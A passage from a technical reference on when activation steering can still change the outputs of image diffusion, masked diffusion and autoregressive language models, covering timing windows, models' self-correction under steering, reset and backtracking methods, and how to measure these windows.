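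Still, late steering might work better with different vectors. Meral and colleagues fitted the late vectors to match the improved model during the second half, without using the scores. If reinforcement learning mostly changed the model's early steps, there was little change for the late vectors to reproduce. Training vectors directly to raise the score in the last 20 steps would better test whether steering can still work that late.

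The evidence from video is much weaker. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) steered a few activations that are dozens of times larger than average. Raising them at the first frame and at the borders of later frames weakens the network's updates there. In Wan2.1, a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, they steered these activations during the first 5, 20 or 50 steps and scored overall video quality from 0 to 100.

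| Steps steered | Quality score |
|---|---|
| None | 82.01 |
| First 5 | 82.13 |
| First 20 | 82.24 |
| First 50 | 82.13 |

Steering the first five steps achieved about half of the best gain, and continuing beyond step 20 did not help. This would fit an early window, but the differences are tiny. The unsteered model scored 81.81 in the main experiment and 82.01 in this one, a gap nearly as large as the best gain from steering. All three versions also start steering at the first step, so they differ only in when it stops. Steering only the last 30 steps would show whether late steering has any effect.

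### Why step numbers don't carry over

Halfway through generation, one model's image may still be much noisier than another's. The noise schedule determines how quickly the noise falls, and the table shows how large this effect is. The ratios are our own calculations from the models' standard schedules.

| Model and schedule | Total steps | Noise-to-signal ratio halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Small-picture model of Wang and colleagues | 100 | 3.4 |
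| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 40 | 3.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Flow matching with evenly spaced noise levels | Any | 1.0 |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 also uses flow matching, but its schedule spends more steps at high noise levels. The noisy picture is a mixture of (1 − t) parts clean picture and t parts noise. Halfway through the 40 steps, t is 0.75, so the ratio of noise to clean picture is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The ratio falls to 1.6 only at about step 26. A push in the first half therefore covers a different range of noise levels than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and this difference may explain part of the strong first-half effect that Meral and colleagues found.

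Noise level is a better guide than step number to when an image can still be changed if the same model is run with a different number of steps. Meral and colleagues fitted their vectors with 40 steps and switched from the early set to the late set at t = 0.75. In further tests with 20 or 28 steps and with other guidance strengths, the same vectors recovered 85–101% of the improved model's gain.

The same noise level can affect two models differently, because noise averages out over more values in a larger picture. A quarter of a 32 × 32 picture contains 256 pixels, so averaging over it reduces independent noise by a factor of 16. Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on a compressed 64 × 64 grid, where a quarter contains 1,024 positions and the factor is 32. At the same noise-to-signal ratio, the coarse layout is therefore easier for the network to detect on the larger grid, and it may settle at a higher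 noise level.

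## What happens when text is denoised instead of written in order?

Steering could change a language model's choice of verb until the model wrote it, but in Stable Diffusion it could reliably move objects only in the earlier steps. This difference may come from the type of content, text or images, or from how it is generated, since the language model writes in order and Stable Diffusion refines the whole image at once. Masked diffusion language models help separate these explanations because they produce text but work on all of it, or on a whole block, at every pass.

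### How tokens become fixed

Because a masked diffusion model can fill positions in any order, each position in the hotel review closes at its own time.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, divide the effect of a push into a direct and an indirect part. If the model can't revise finished tokens, pushing the activations at a finished position can't change the token there, so the direct effect comes only from positions that are still masked. A push at a finished position can still act indirectly, because the masked positions attend to it. Zhou and colleagues assume that the direct effect is larger but don't test this.

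*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) notes that the order in which the model fills positions strongly affects both quality and speed. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared three orders on 800 maths problems with Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model that fixed one token per pass. It solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% with the two orders that started where it was most certain.

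Under the two better rules, the active sparse autoencoder features at masked positions changed a lot at first and then quickly settled. At finished positions, the features in the deeper layers kept changing as the surrounding text was filled in, so a finished token can still change meaning. For example, if "cold" is already in the hotel review, later passes determine whether it describes the welcome or the beer.

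Many of these models also generate text in blocks from left to right. With blocks of ten tokens, the model denoises tokens 1 to 10 over several passes, then tokens 11 to 20. When it reaches the sixth block, the first 50 tokens are fixed, as they would be in token-by-token generation, but all ten tokens in the new block can still change. "Late" steering can therefore mean steering in a late block or in a late pass within any block.

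### When topic, sentiment and style emerge

Zhou and colleagues measured how three attributes develop in four models. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and looked for features that distinguish sports news from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing. They then generated 5,000 texts per model, kept those that clearly had an attribute, and recorded the average strength of that attribute's features at every step.

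They divided each run into eight equal stages and calculated the share of the features' total growth that occurred in each stage, counting any decline as zero. The table gives the results for the deepest layer they studied.

| Model | Parameters | Length of run | When the features grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 1,024 steps | 71% of topic growth in the first eighth |
| SEDD | 124 million | 1,024 steps | 75% of topic growth in the first eighth |
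| LLaDA | 8 billion | 64 steps | 72% of sentiment growth in the first eighth, 27–35% for topic and style |
| Dream | 7 billion | 256 steps | All growth in the last quarter |

In MDLM, topic reached half of its growth by step 22, 2% of the way through the run, while sentiment took until step 232, or 23%. The texts were 1,024 tokens long, so if the model filled positions at a steady rate, about 22 tokens were visible at step 22. A few words such as "midfield" may be enough to mark a text as sports news. This fits the theory of critical windows, in which a choice that affects many positions settles early.

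The order varies, however. In LLaDA, sentiment grew earlier than topic. The prompts may have contributed, because openings such as "The experience was" invite a judgement straight away. But with the same prompts, nothing grew in Dream until the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because Dream's developers built it by retraining an autoregressive model to fill in masks.

Feature growth doesn't measure the probability of an outcome without steering (q) or the highest probability that steering can give it (V). A text's topic could be nearly certain before its features become strong, or still undecided afterwards. Masking part of the text again and regenerating it would measure commitment directly.

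### Matching the push to the emergence

Based on these measurements, Zhou and colleagues designed an adaptive schedule that steers most when an attribute's features are growing fastest. In stage b, the strength is

α_b = α · f_b / f_max

f_b is the share of growth in that stage, and f_max is the largest share in any stage. If 71% of the growth happens in the first stage and 7.1% in the second, steering has full strength in the first and a tenth of that strength in the second. Each attribute and layer has its own schedule.

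A simple model shows what such a schedule can gain. Suppose a push of strength αₖ at step k shifts the attribute by sₖαₖ and costs ½cₖαₖ². The cost is the KL divergence from the unsteered run, which adds up over the steps. The best schedule makes αₖ proportional to sₖ/cₖ. If all steps have the same c, its advantage over uniform steering at equal total cost is

ρ = √(K Σ sₖ²) / Σ sₖ

where K is the number of steps. For example, if steering works equally well at two of ten steps and not at all at the others, ρ = √20/2 ≈ 2.2. The best schedule then shifts the attribute 2.2 times as far at the same cost, or equally far at a fifth of the cost. If all steps respond equally, ρ is 1 and timing doesn't matter.

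The values of sₖ are hard to measure, so the adaptive schedule uses feature growth instead. Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the model responds most to steering when the features grow fastest, but have not verified this.

The next table compares the two schedules, each at the strength that gave the most control within set limits on quality. Control is a classifier's average confidence that the text has the intended attribute. The figures are averages over topic, sentiment and style. Lower perplexity generally means more natural text.

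| Model | Control, uniform | Control, adaptive | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, uniform | Perplexity, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 46.0 | 86.3 | 59.7 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 48.1 | 83.8 | 48.9 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 8.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 |

On MDLM, the adaptive schedule removed two-thirds of the increase in perplexity and lost almost no control. On SEDD, the better quality came with less control. The same happened on LLaDA, where control fell from 95.0% to 84.8% and fluency rose from 2.56 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. (Perplexity is misleading for LLaDA, because strong steering makes it repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to predict.)

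The adaptive schedule gave better quality than uniform steering in 82.2% of comparisons at equal control, but it gave more control in only 46.7% of comparisons at equal quality. Its quality was at least as good in 97.5% of comparisons at the same nominal α, but this is weak evidence because the adaptive schedule never steers more strongly than the uniform one and usually steers less.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler schedule that steers at constant strength, and only during the shortest run of stages containing 80% of the growth. At equal control, the adaptive schedule gave better quality in 71.5% of comparisons, so varying the strength seems to help more than just limiting steering to those stages.

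The cost model also predicts that attributes with more concentrated growth should gain more from the adaptive schedule. The three attributes ranked exactly as predicted on three of the four models, and the probability of an overall match at least this good by chance is about 0.7%. However, this analysis measures quality by fluency for LLaDA and by perplexity for the others. If we use the published fluency scores for all four models, only LLaDA's ranking matches exactly, and the probability of a chance match at least as good rises to about 6%.

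All three schedules apply steering while the features are growing fastest. The results therefore show that steering at other times often lowers quality for little benefit, but not that steering can't work then. Testing that would require applying an equally strong push only while the features are not growing.

### First passes against last passes

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) varied the timing more directly by changing only the passes at which they steered a safety-related behaviour in LLaDA-8B-Instruct. The model generated its answers in blocks.

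Steering the first passes of each block had the strongest effect. Steering more passes increased the effect, but by less each time. Steering only the last passes had little effect until the span included relatively early ones. Steering at regular intervals had an intermediate effect, and the first pass seemed to account for most of it.

The first five passes and the last five are equal in length, but the steering direction was the same at every pass and may have suited the early ones better.

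In another test, Shnaidman and colleagues steered only the first passes of the first block, which worked about as well as steering the first passes of every block. The opening of the answer evidently determined much of what followed, as it often does in autoregressive models. Steering a much later block might change a feature that depends less on the opening, such as the star rating at the end of a hotel review.

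The two studies examined different behaviours, and Shnaidman and colleagues did not test Dream, so the result for early passes may not conflict with Dream's late emergence. If feature growth is a good guide to timing, steering sentiment in Dream should work best near the end of denoising.

### Do the models represent their own progress?

Image diffusion networks usually receive the current noise level as an input. LLaDA and Dream do not, although they could in principle work out their progress from the number of masks. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models do this. They trained small networks to predict the share of finished tokens from the activation at a single position in LLaDA-1.5 or Dream. In LLaDA, the predictions explained more than half of the variation at every layer, and the results for Dream were similar.

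They then shifted this signal. For each layer, they computed the average activation μ at 100 levels of progress, and replaced an activation h by

h' = h − μ(current progress) + μ(target progress)

When Rulli and colleagues shifted the signal near the end of the network towards a later stage, the model's predictions became more confident. Shifting it towards an earlier stage made them less confident, while random shifts of the same size caused no consistent change in confidence. Shifts in early layers also had little consistent effect, because later layers corrected most of them.

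Shifting the signal backwards might keep a choice open for longer if the decoding rule requires a certain level of confidence before filling a position, though it can't reopen a finished token. Suppose the model fills a position once its top candidate has a probability of 0.9. If the shift lowers that probability from 0.92 to 0.85, the position stays masked for at least one more pass. Under a rule that fills a fixed number of positions per pass, lower confidence everywhere would not delay anything, though it could change the order in which positions are filled.

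Lower confidence could also make steering more effective while a position is open. Raising an alternative word's logit by 1 increases a 1% probability to 2.7%, but a 10% probability to 23%. However, unintended words also become more likely.

Nobody seems to have tested either possibility. Rulli and colleagues measured average changes in the models' predictions, not which tokens changed, and left using the signal in decoding to future work. A suitable experiment would shift the signal backwards, apply a second push towards a negative review at different passes, and check whether that push works at later passes than usual without making the text worse.

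### Is it the content or the order?

Topic emerged almost at once in MDLM but only in the last quarter in Dream, so the kind of content alone can't determine when windows close. Repeated refinement can't explain the difference either, because all four text models generate that way. The texts also differed in length, and only LLaDA and Dream received prompts, which may have affected the timing. Training probably matters too, if Dream's late emergence does come from its earlier autoregressive training.

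Dream allows a closer comparison because it was retrained from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model. Wang and colleagues steered Dream and Qwen2.5-7B with sparse autoencoder features and scored the results on both the intended concept and fluency. At the deepest layer, Dream scored up to 0.38 and Qwen scored −0.02, but at one middle layer Qwen scored 0.14 and Dream at most 0.11. Refinement may therefore make text easier to steer at some layers. Because Dream was steered at every pass, the results can't show when steering stops being able to change the text.

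The experiments on blocks support the idea that how a model generates text affects when steering works. Steering had the most effect in the early passes within a block, even though the model can fill a block's positions in any order. The blocks themselves are generated from left to right, and steering had the most effect in the first one. In both cases, steering had more effect when less of the text was fixed. The amount of fixed text may matter more than whether the fixed tokens come first.

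This can't fully explain images, where objects stop moving well before the last pass even though no part of the picture is final until then. The network's response to the half-finished picture must keep the layout in place. Masked text can settle in both ways. Its finished tokens usually stay fixed, and the remaining positions may follow the topic those tokens suggest, even though steering could still change those positions.

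## Can an outcome that has been lost be recovered?

Recovery can mean that a steered model returns to its original course by itself, which undoes the steering. It can also mean that an operator restores an option the output had already ruled out, usually by discarding part of that output.

### Models that start again while being steered

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a language model sometimes abandons a steered answer partway through and begins a new one. They call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every generated token, they added the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question to the model's activations. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on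 average. Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. Its answer began with standing, sitting and lying, continued with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law of refraction. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

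Of this model's 4,877 steered answers, 7.4% contained a restart, and 3.8% ended with a better attempt than the first. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Since the comparison included only one large model, the difference between models could come from size, architecture or training.

The 3.8% excludes answers in which the model gradually returned to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count these with a second scoring method, but it gave gradual recoveries much higher scores than a human did, so we don't know how common they are.

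### What triggers a restart and what sustains it

To find what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in steered runs on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, but only about half of the steered ones did. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the change that steering makes to its activations. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

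The next experiment tested why answers stay on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. Using 447 episodes of self-correction, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text. Text with no on-topic beginning scored 8.7. Text that continued an on-topic passage of the same length as the model's own correction scored 30.4, and text that followed a real correction scored 54.5. On-topic context accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. The rest may come from the corrective wording, some internal mechanism, or selection. The paper's definition implies that all 447 episodes were successful recoveries, which would give them an advantage over continuations that were not selected for success.

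Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to restarts. Setting 26 autoencoder features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features did not lower it.

Prompting had a larger effect. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart to 31.7% and the share with a successful recovery to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction, so it made restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also increased restarts without changing their success rate. The experiment covered only one training recipe, which did not include steering during training.

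A model may also counteract steering within a single step, with no visible correction in its output. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers tend to move altered activations back towards regions that ordinary text occupies. They call these regions basins. A push that stays within a basin may fade over the following layers, while a stronger one can move the activation into another basin. In their example, one strong push at the first token of an answer about why the sky is blue made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse. The activations at later tokens also fell in the refusal basin, without further steering. The experiments don't show whether basins contribute to the explicit restarts.

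### Why the finished output matters

A model can undo an early redirection, so we have to judge a window of controllability by finished outputs. Suppose steering makes 80% of hotel reviews negative by token 60, but a tenth of these later return to praise. If no other reviews turn negative, only 72% are negative at the end. If the window requires a 75% success rate, scoring at token 60 would wrongly place the point where steering began inside it.

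Brief steering could be especially vulnerable to restarts, which became more common when steering stopped. However, the steered topics in these experiments clearly did not fit the questions. A complaint about damp is a normal part of a hotel review, so it should be less likely to trigger a restart.

Visible reconsideration is also poor evidence that an outcome has changed. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. In 84–89% of responses, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed it five to nine times on average.

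The researchers could also control this re-checking. They computed a direction from low to high stated confidence and steered along it after the model proposed an answer partway through its reasoning. Adding the direction shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, while subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and almost five more proposals. Subtracting it might lead the model to reconsider an answer without deleting any text, because only the last answer counts. But the model may re-check for longer and still give the same answer.

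### What makes an outcome reachable again

The reachable set cannot grow while the rules stay the same, so a lost outcome becomes reachable again only if someone resets the state or allows a new kind of intervention. In the three-token example, two positive tokens made a negative majority impossible. Deleting the second one restores a 64% chance of a negative text, and deleting both restores 89.6%. Extending the text to five tokens instead would allow a negative majority if all three remaining tokens were negative, which steering would achieve with probability 0.8³, or 51%.

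If resets had no drawbacks and were always allowed, no window would close before the output was used. In practice, resets take computation and may destroy content worth keeping.

### Deleting tokens and writing them again

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) combines steering with deletion in a method called Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). After each token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability p that the answer has departed from the desired behaviour. If p exceeds a threshold β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and steers from there to the end with strength α·p. It does this at most once per answer.

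FASB was tested with Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% |
| Steer after detection, without deleting anything | 62.1% |
| Decide from the question alone whether to steer | 72.6% |
| Delete ten tokens, then steer (FASB) | 80.6% |
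| Return to the beginning after detection, then steer | 81.6% |
| Finish the answer, check it, then start again if necessary | 82.0% |

Going back and then steering raised the score by 18 points over steering from the point of detection. But many of these resets were complete restarts. At the threshold that produced the 80.6%, FASB detected 304 of 407 departures within the first ten tokens. It starts checking only at token 10, so in these cases it deleted the whole answer.

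The table may also be misleading in showing late steering as worse than no steering. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, FASB should rarely intervene, yet it scored only 54.9%, well below the unsteered model, so something other than steering seems to have lowered the scores. Late steering improved on that 54.9%.

Deleting ten tokens adds only ten tokens of computation, whereas checking a finished answer and starting again roughly doubles the work. But ten may not be enough. With a threshold of 0.6, most detections came after token 20 and the score fell to 63.3%. Deleting more tokens generally improved the results, although a higher threshold also makes FASB miss some departures.

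A language model can also learn to discard an unsafe partial answer and start again, as *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes.

### Noticing at token 120 a choice made at token 40

Suppose a 200-token hotel review turns positive at token 40, but someone who wants a negative review notices only after token 120. The table compares four ways to respond, using calculations made for this reference.

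| Response | Tokens kept | Tokens generated in total | Share of the final text that steering can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer from token 121 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| Go back ten tokens | 110 | 210 | 45% |
| Go back to token 40 | 39 | 281 | 80.5% |
| Start again | 0 | 320 | 100% |

Going back to token 40 discards 81 tokens and increases the computation by about 40%. It also discards anything useful in those tokens, such as an accurate description of the swimming pool. Going back only ten tokens does not remove the shift to praise.

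The best response depends on the target. If only the final verdict has to be negative, steering onwards may work. If a negative verdict had a probability of 0.5 before token 40 and has 0.01 after token 120, raising it to 0.9 takes at least 3.8 nats over the last 80 tokens, or 0.048 per token. Going back to before token 40 lowers this minimum to 0.37 nats over 161 tokens, or 0.0023 per token, about a twentieth of the per-token amount. If the whole review has to be negative, even perfect steering from token 121 leaves the 81 tokens of praise already written.

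Going back without steering is also possible, but it leaves the result to chance. If each new attempt has a 50% chance of turning negative, and each failure again goes unnoticed until token 120, the average total is 362 tokens. Steering that raises the chance to 90% reduces the average to 290.

These figures assume that we know the choice occurred at token 40. Finding that token by resampling could use far more tokens than it saves. Locating one change among 120 tokens by repeated halving takes about seven checks, which use roughly 20,000 tokens in total at 20 completions per check. Starting again takes only 39 more tokens than going back to token 40, so searching makes sense only if the beginning is worth keeping or each check takes much less compute, for example with a probe.

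### Adding noise back to a picture

Image models can return to an earlier stage by adding noise. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes*, take a picture from a low noise level σ_low back to a higher one, σ_high:

x' = x + √(σ_high² − σ_low²) · z

where z is fresh random noise. This requires no run of the network, but the model then has to denoise the picture again. The method repeats the cycle K times to repair errors that have accumulated during generation. In the researchers' bound, the earlier error shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)ᴷ, where λ is between 0 and 1, while the allowance for new errors grows in proportion to K + 1. With λ = 0.3, three cycles leave 34% of the earlier error but make the allowance for new errors four times as large.

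Changing the dog's position requires adding enough noise to make it undecided again, as in the forward-reverse experiment. In the example with two clusters, the position settled between noise times of 4.37 and 2.05. Going back only to 1.5 would therefore leave the dog where it is, while going back to 4.37 would let its position change but also erase most of what settled later, perhaps including the dog's breed and the texture of the sand.

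If someone notices the dog's position after step 40 of 50 and returns to the noise level after step 15, the model must repeat 25 steps, so the run takes 75 passes instead of 50. A saved copy of the state after step 15 would allow an exact return, but it takes up storage.

A reset doesn't remove whatever caused the unwanted outcome. *GuardPaint* (2026), which describes a method for removing unsafe content from pictures, reports this problem with one way of returning a corrected picture to a noisier state. The procedure used the original prompt, which pulled the picture back towards the content the correction had removed.

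*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changes the instructions when it returns a picture to an earlier step. At selected steps, a vision-language model examines a preview of the picture and lists what is missing and what doesn't belong. The method goes back one step while guiding the picture away from the unwanted content, then denoises it with the missing content added to the prompt. Each check requires extra runs of both the image network and the vision-language model. Going back a single step preserves most of the picture, but is unlikely to allow changes to a layout that settled ten steps earlier.

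Such checks can come too early or too late. *TIDIER* (2026), which describes a method for detecting and repairing hateful images, reports that early previews show too little and cause false alarms, while a check at the last step leaves too few steps to correct the image. Adding noise back eases the second problem by providing more steps for the correction, but the model has to repeat steps it has already run.

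### Masking text again

In masked diffusion models, a reset can turn finished tokens back into masks. ReMDM, introduced in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), does this to each finished token with some probability at each pass. It works with existing models without retraining (*Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning*, 2026).

Masking can preserve more than deletion does. If praise fills the middle of a review, an operator can mask that part and keep the ending. Random masking is less precise. If a feature shows at n positions and a reset masks each position with probability m, all traces disappear with probability mⁿ. Masking half the text has a 50% chance of removing a star rating that appears once, but only a 0.1% chance of removing a topic that shows at ten positions. Even masking 90% of the text removes all ten traces only 35% of the time.

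Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026), in *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, prove a bound that describes the trade-off:

error after reset ≤ ρ · error before reset + ε

The error is the KL divergence between the correct distribution of texts and the model's. More masking lowers ρ, so less of the earlier error survives, but it usually raises ε, the error in refilling, because the model has less text to work from. The method therefore starts with heavy masking and reduces it once the predictions stop changing.

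On hard Sudoku puzzles, repeated random masking raised a small model's accuracy from 48.7% to 93.5%, and special training on its own mistakes raised it further to 97.5%. When the method masked the specially trained model's least confident digits instead of random ones, accuracy reached only 69.6%. The model probably gave some wrong digits a high probability, so this rule left them in place.

The largest budget took about 77 times as long as standard decoding. Sudoku also has one correct solution, and the visible digits help determine it. In a hotel review, the praise left after a reset would make the model more likely to write praise again, so the model would probably need steering while it fills the gaps.

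### Outputs that nobody can withdraw

Resets work only while nobody has used the output. Many chat systems show text as the model writes it, so a reader may see the praise at token 40 before a reset. The system can still delete the praise from the screen or add a correction, but if the target concerns what the reader sees, that part of the output is already final.

A system can still revise text the user hasn't seen if it delays the display. To undo a choice made at token 40 after generating token 120, it would have to hold back 81 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, this would delay the display by about 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for FASB's ten tokens.

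The limit is stricter for agents, which act through other software. Agents that browse the web can sometimes return to an earlier page and repeat the steps from there. But *WebOperator* (2025) points out that destructive actions can invalidate saved states, making it impossible or unsafe to return to them. Its agent first tries to rebuild an earlier state in a separate browser tab and gives up if the pages don't match.

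Many actions are reversible, however. In the tests reported in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026), backtracking rescued a failing run in 857 of 1,118 attempts, or 77%. This rate covers failures on test tasks such as filling in forms and sorting lists, so it doesn't measure how often an agent could take back a payment or an email.

A reset is still simple before the agent acts. An agent usually acts by writing a tool call, a piece of text that makes another program do something. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks the call as the agent writes it and, if the call breaks a rule, deletes only the part after the last valid piece. If an agent sends an email at token 60 of a 200-token run, the window for stopping it closes when the program executes the call, even though the agent still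 has 140 tokens to write.

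## How is a window measured for a given model and feature?

To find when a review's tone or a dog's position can no longer change, researchers have to steer from many different steps and compare the finished outputs. No log records that point, although a log can record exactly when an agent sent an email. The procedure below is original to this reference and uses the definitions of qₖ and Vₖ.

### An onset sweep

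1. Choose a readout and a target. For the hotel review, the readout could be a classifier's verdict on the whole text, and the target a negative verdict at least 75% of the time.
2. Fix the admissible interventions: the direction, the layers, the range of strengths and the steps at which steering may act. Also set a quality floor, such as a fluency score that 95% of unsteered reviews reach.
3. Generate reviews without steering and save the state of each at several onsets, for example before tokens 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 96.
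4. From every saved state, let the model finish the review without steering. The share of negative reviews above the quality floor estimates qₖ.
5. From the same states, finish the reviews with steering. The share that now succeeds estimates a lower bound on Vₖ.
6. Plot both shares against the onset. The window contains the onsets where the steered share is at least 75%, and the gap between the curves shows how much of that is due to steering.

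The saved state can be just the tokens for a language model and the partly denoised image for an image model. With flow matching or greedy decoding, repeating a completion from the same state gives the same result, so the sweep needs more starting states rather than repeated completions.

### A later start usually means fewer steered steps

When a later onset also shortens the steering span, a fall in success is hard to interpret. Three designs deal with this differently.

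| Design | Steered tokens in a 100-token review | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pulse | 1–10, 11–20 or 21–30 | When an equally long push works best | Whether longer steering would still work late |
| Onset to end | 1–100, 11–100 or 21–100 | Whether a late start can still reach the target | Whether a decline comes from timing or from less steering |
| Start to cut-off | 1–10, 1–20 or 1–30 | How soon steering can stop | Whether steering can start late |

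He et al. moved a one-step pulse, while Zhu and Zhu varied the cut-off. Steering from the onset to the end best matches the definition of a window, which allows pushes at every remaining step. The moving pulse is better for explaining why a window closes.

A fixed budget, as used by Eshraghi and colleagues, is another way to equalise the amount of steering. In an onset sweep, one could allow ten pushes after each onset and use one of their gates to place them, though late onsets would still leave fewer positions to choose from.

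Testing early-only and late-only steering can show whether one can replace the other. Suppose steering the whole review raises the success rate by 60 percentage points, steering only the first half raises it by 50, and steering only the second half raises it by 45. Either half alone gives most of the full effect, so they can largely replace each other. If each half alone raised the rate by only 10 points, getting most of the 60-point gain would require steering both. In the experiment by Meral and colleagues on legible text in images, early steering alone achieved nearly the full effect, and late steering could not replace it.

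Even with equal pushes, tokens 11 and 51 differ in the text that precedes them as well as in position. *SteerAct* (2026), which steers robot control models, acknowledges a similar limit in its timing tests, which don't separate the phase of a task from the state at that instant. For the hotel review, one could compare onsets at which qₖ is about the same. Any remaining difference in success would then be less likely to come from how far the review had already turned to praise.

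### Strength is a second boundary

Steering can be too weak to have an effect or so strong that it breaks the text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped both kinds of failure in 1.4 million steered answers. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from emojis to the persona of a lawyer, on 50 prompts. They tested 45 strengths for directions computed from a difference in means and 18 for directions taken from a linear classifier.

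A language model labelled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt, and otherwise successful. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Across all the strengths tested, only 11–23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. For some concepts, answers went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide usable range.

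All of these runs were steered from the start, so they don't show how the usable range of strengths changes with the onset. The range may well narrow when steering starts later. After 50 tokens of praise, turning a review negative probably takes stronger steering, which may degrade the text too much. The window would then close at the onset where the weakest strength that works is also the strongest the quality floor allows. A full measurement would therefore vary both onset and strength.

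A sweep that tunes the strength at only one onset can miss this boundary. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show why with a simplified language model. From their definitions, it follows that steering changes the probability of the next token z to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(αM(z))

where M(z) is the average log probability of z in the contexts with the feature, minus the average in those without it. They prove that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Where the peak lies depends on the context.

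The following numbers are our own example. Suppose only three words can come next in the review.

| Next word | Probability after praise | Probability after complaints | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| damp | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| filthy | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The probability of "damp" peaks at a steering strength of 1.29 after praise, but at 0.29 after complaints. A strength of 1.29 after complaints gives "filthy" a probability of 67% and "damp" only 32%, while a strength of 0.29 would be too weak after praise. A success curve measured at one fixed strength could therefore fall even though a different strength would still work.

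The remedy is to tune the strength separately at each onset, as Zhu and Zhu did for each span. The tuning should use different reviews from the final measurement, because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives this warning about its own scores, which are the best over a grid of layers and strengths. For example, if ten strengths all succeed half the time and we test each on 50 reviews, the best one will appear to succeed about 61% of the time.

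### What should count as a success?

A sentiment classifier may well rate "damp damp damp" as a negative review. The quality floor prevents such outputs from counting as successes, but they must stay in the total. If 60 of 100 steered reviews are broken and 36 of the other 40 are negative, the success rate is 36%, not 90%.

Every onset also needs a control with random directions of the same length, applied at the same steps, because any strong push may disturb the text and may disturb it more early on. If random pushes produce as many negative reviews as the sentiment direction does, the curve shows only how easily the text can be disturbed.

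A steering direction can outperform random directions and still control something other than the intended feature. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed directions from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo (always option A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Under all five new assignments, steering favoured the target answer's original letter more than its meaning. On another dataset of social judgements, the meaning had the larger effect overall.

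In that study, multiple-choice and open-ended tests could also lead to different conclusions. A sweep should therefore use at least two readouts, such as the star rating and the tone of the text. If steering changes only one, the window applies to that readout, not to the reviewer's opinion in general.

Averaging success rates across reviews can hide differences in when their windows close. Suppose steering works 95% of the time before a window closes and 5% afterward, and the window closes at token 20 in half the reviews and at token 80 in the rest. Between those tokens, the average success rate is 50%, although no review has a rate near 50%. By the 75% standard, the window measured from the average closes at token 20, even though half the windows stay open until token 80. Plotting the share of windows still open at each token would show both closing times.

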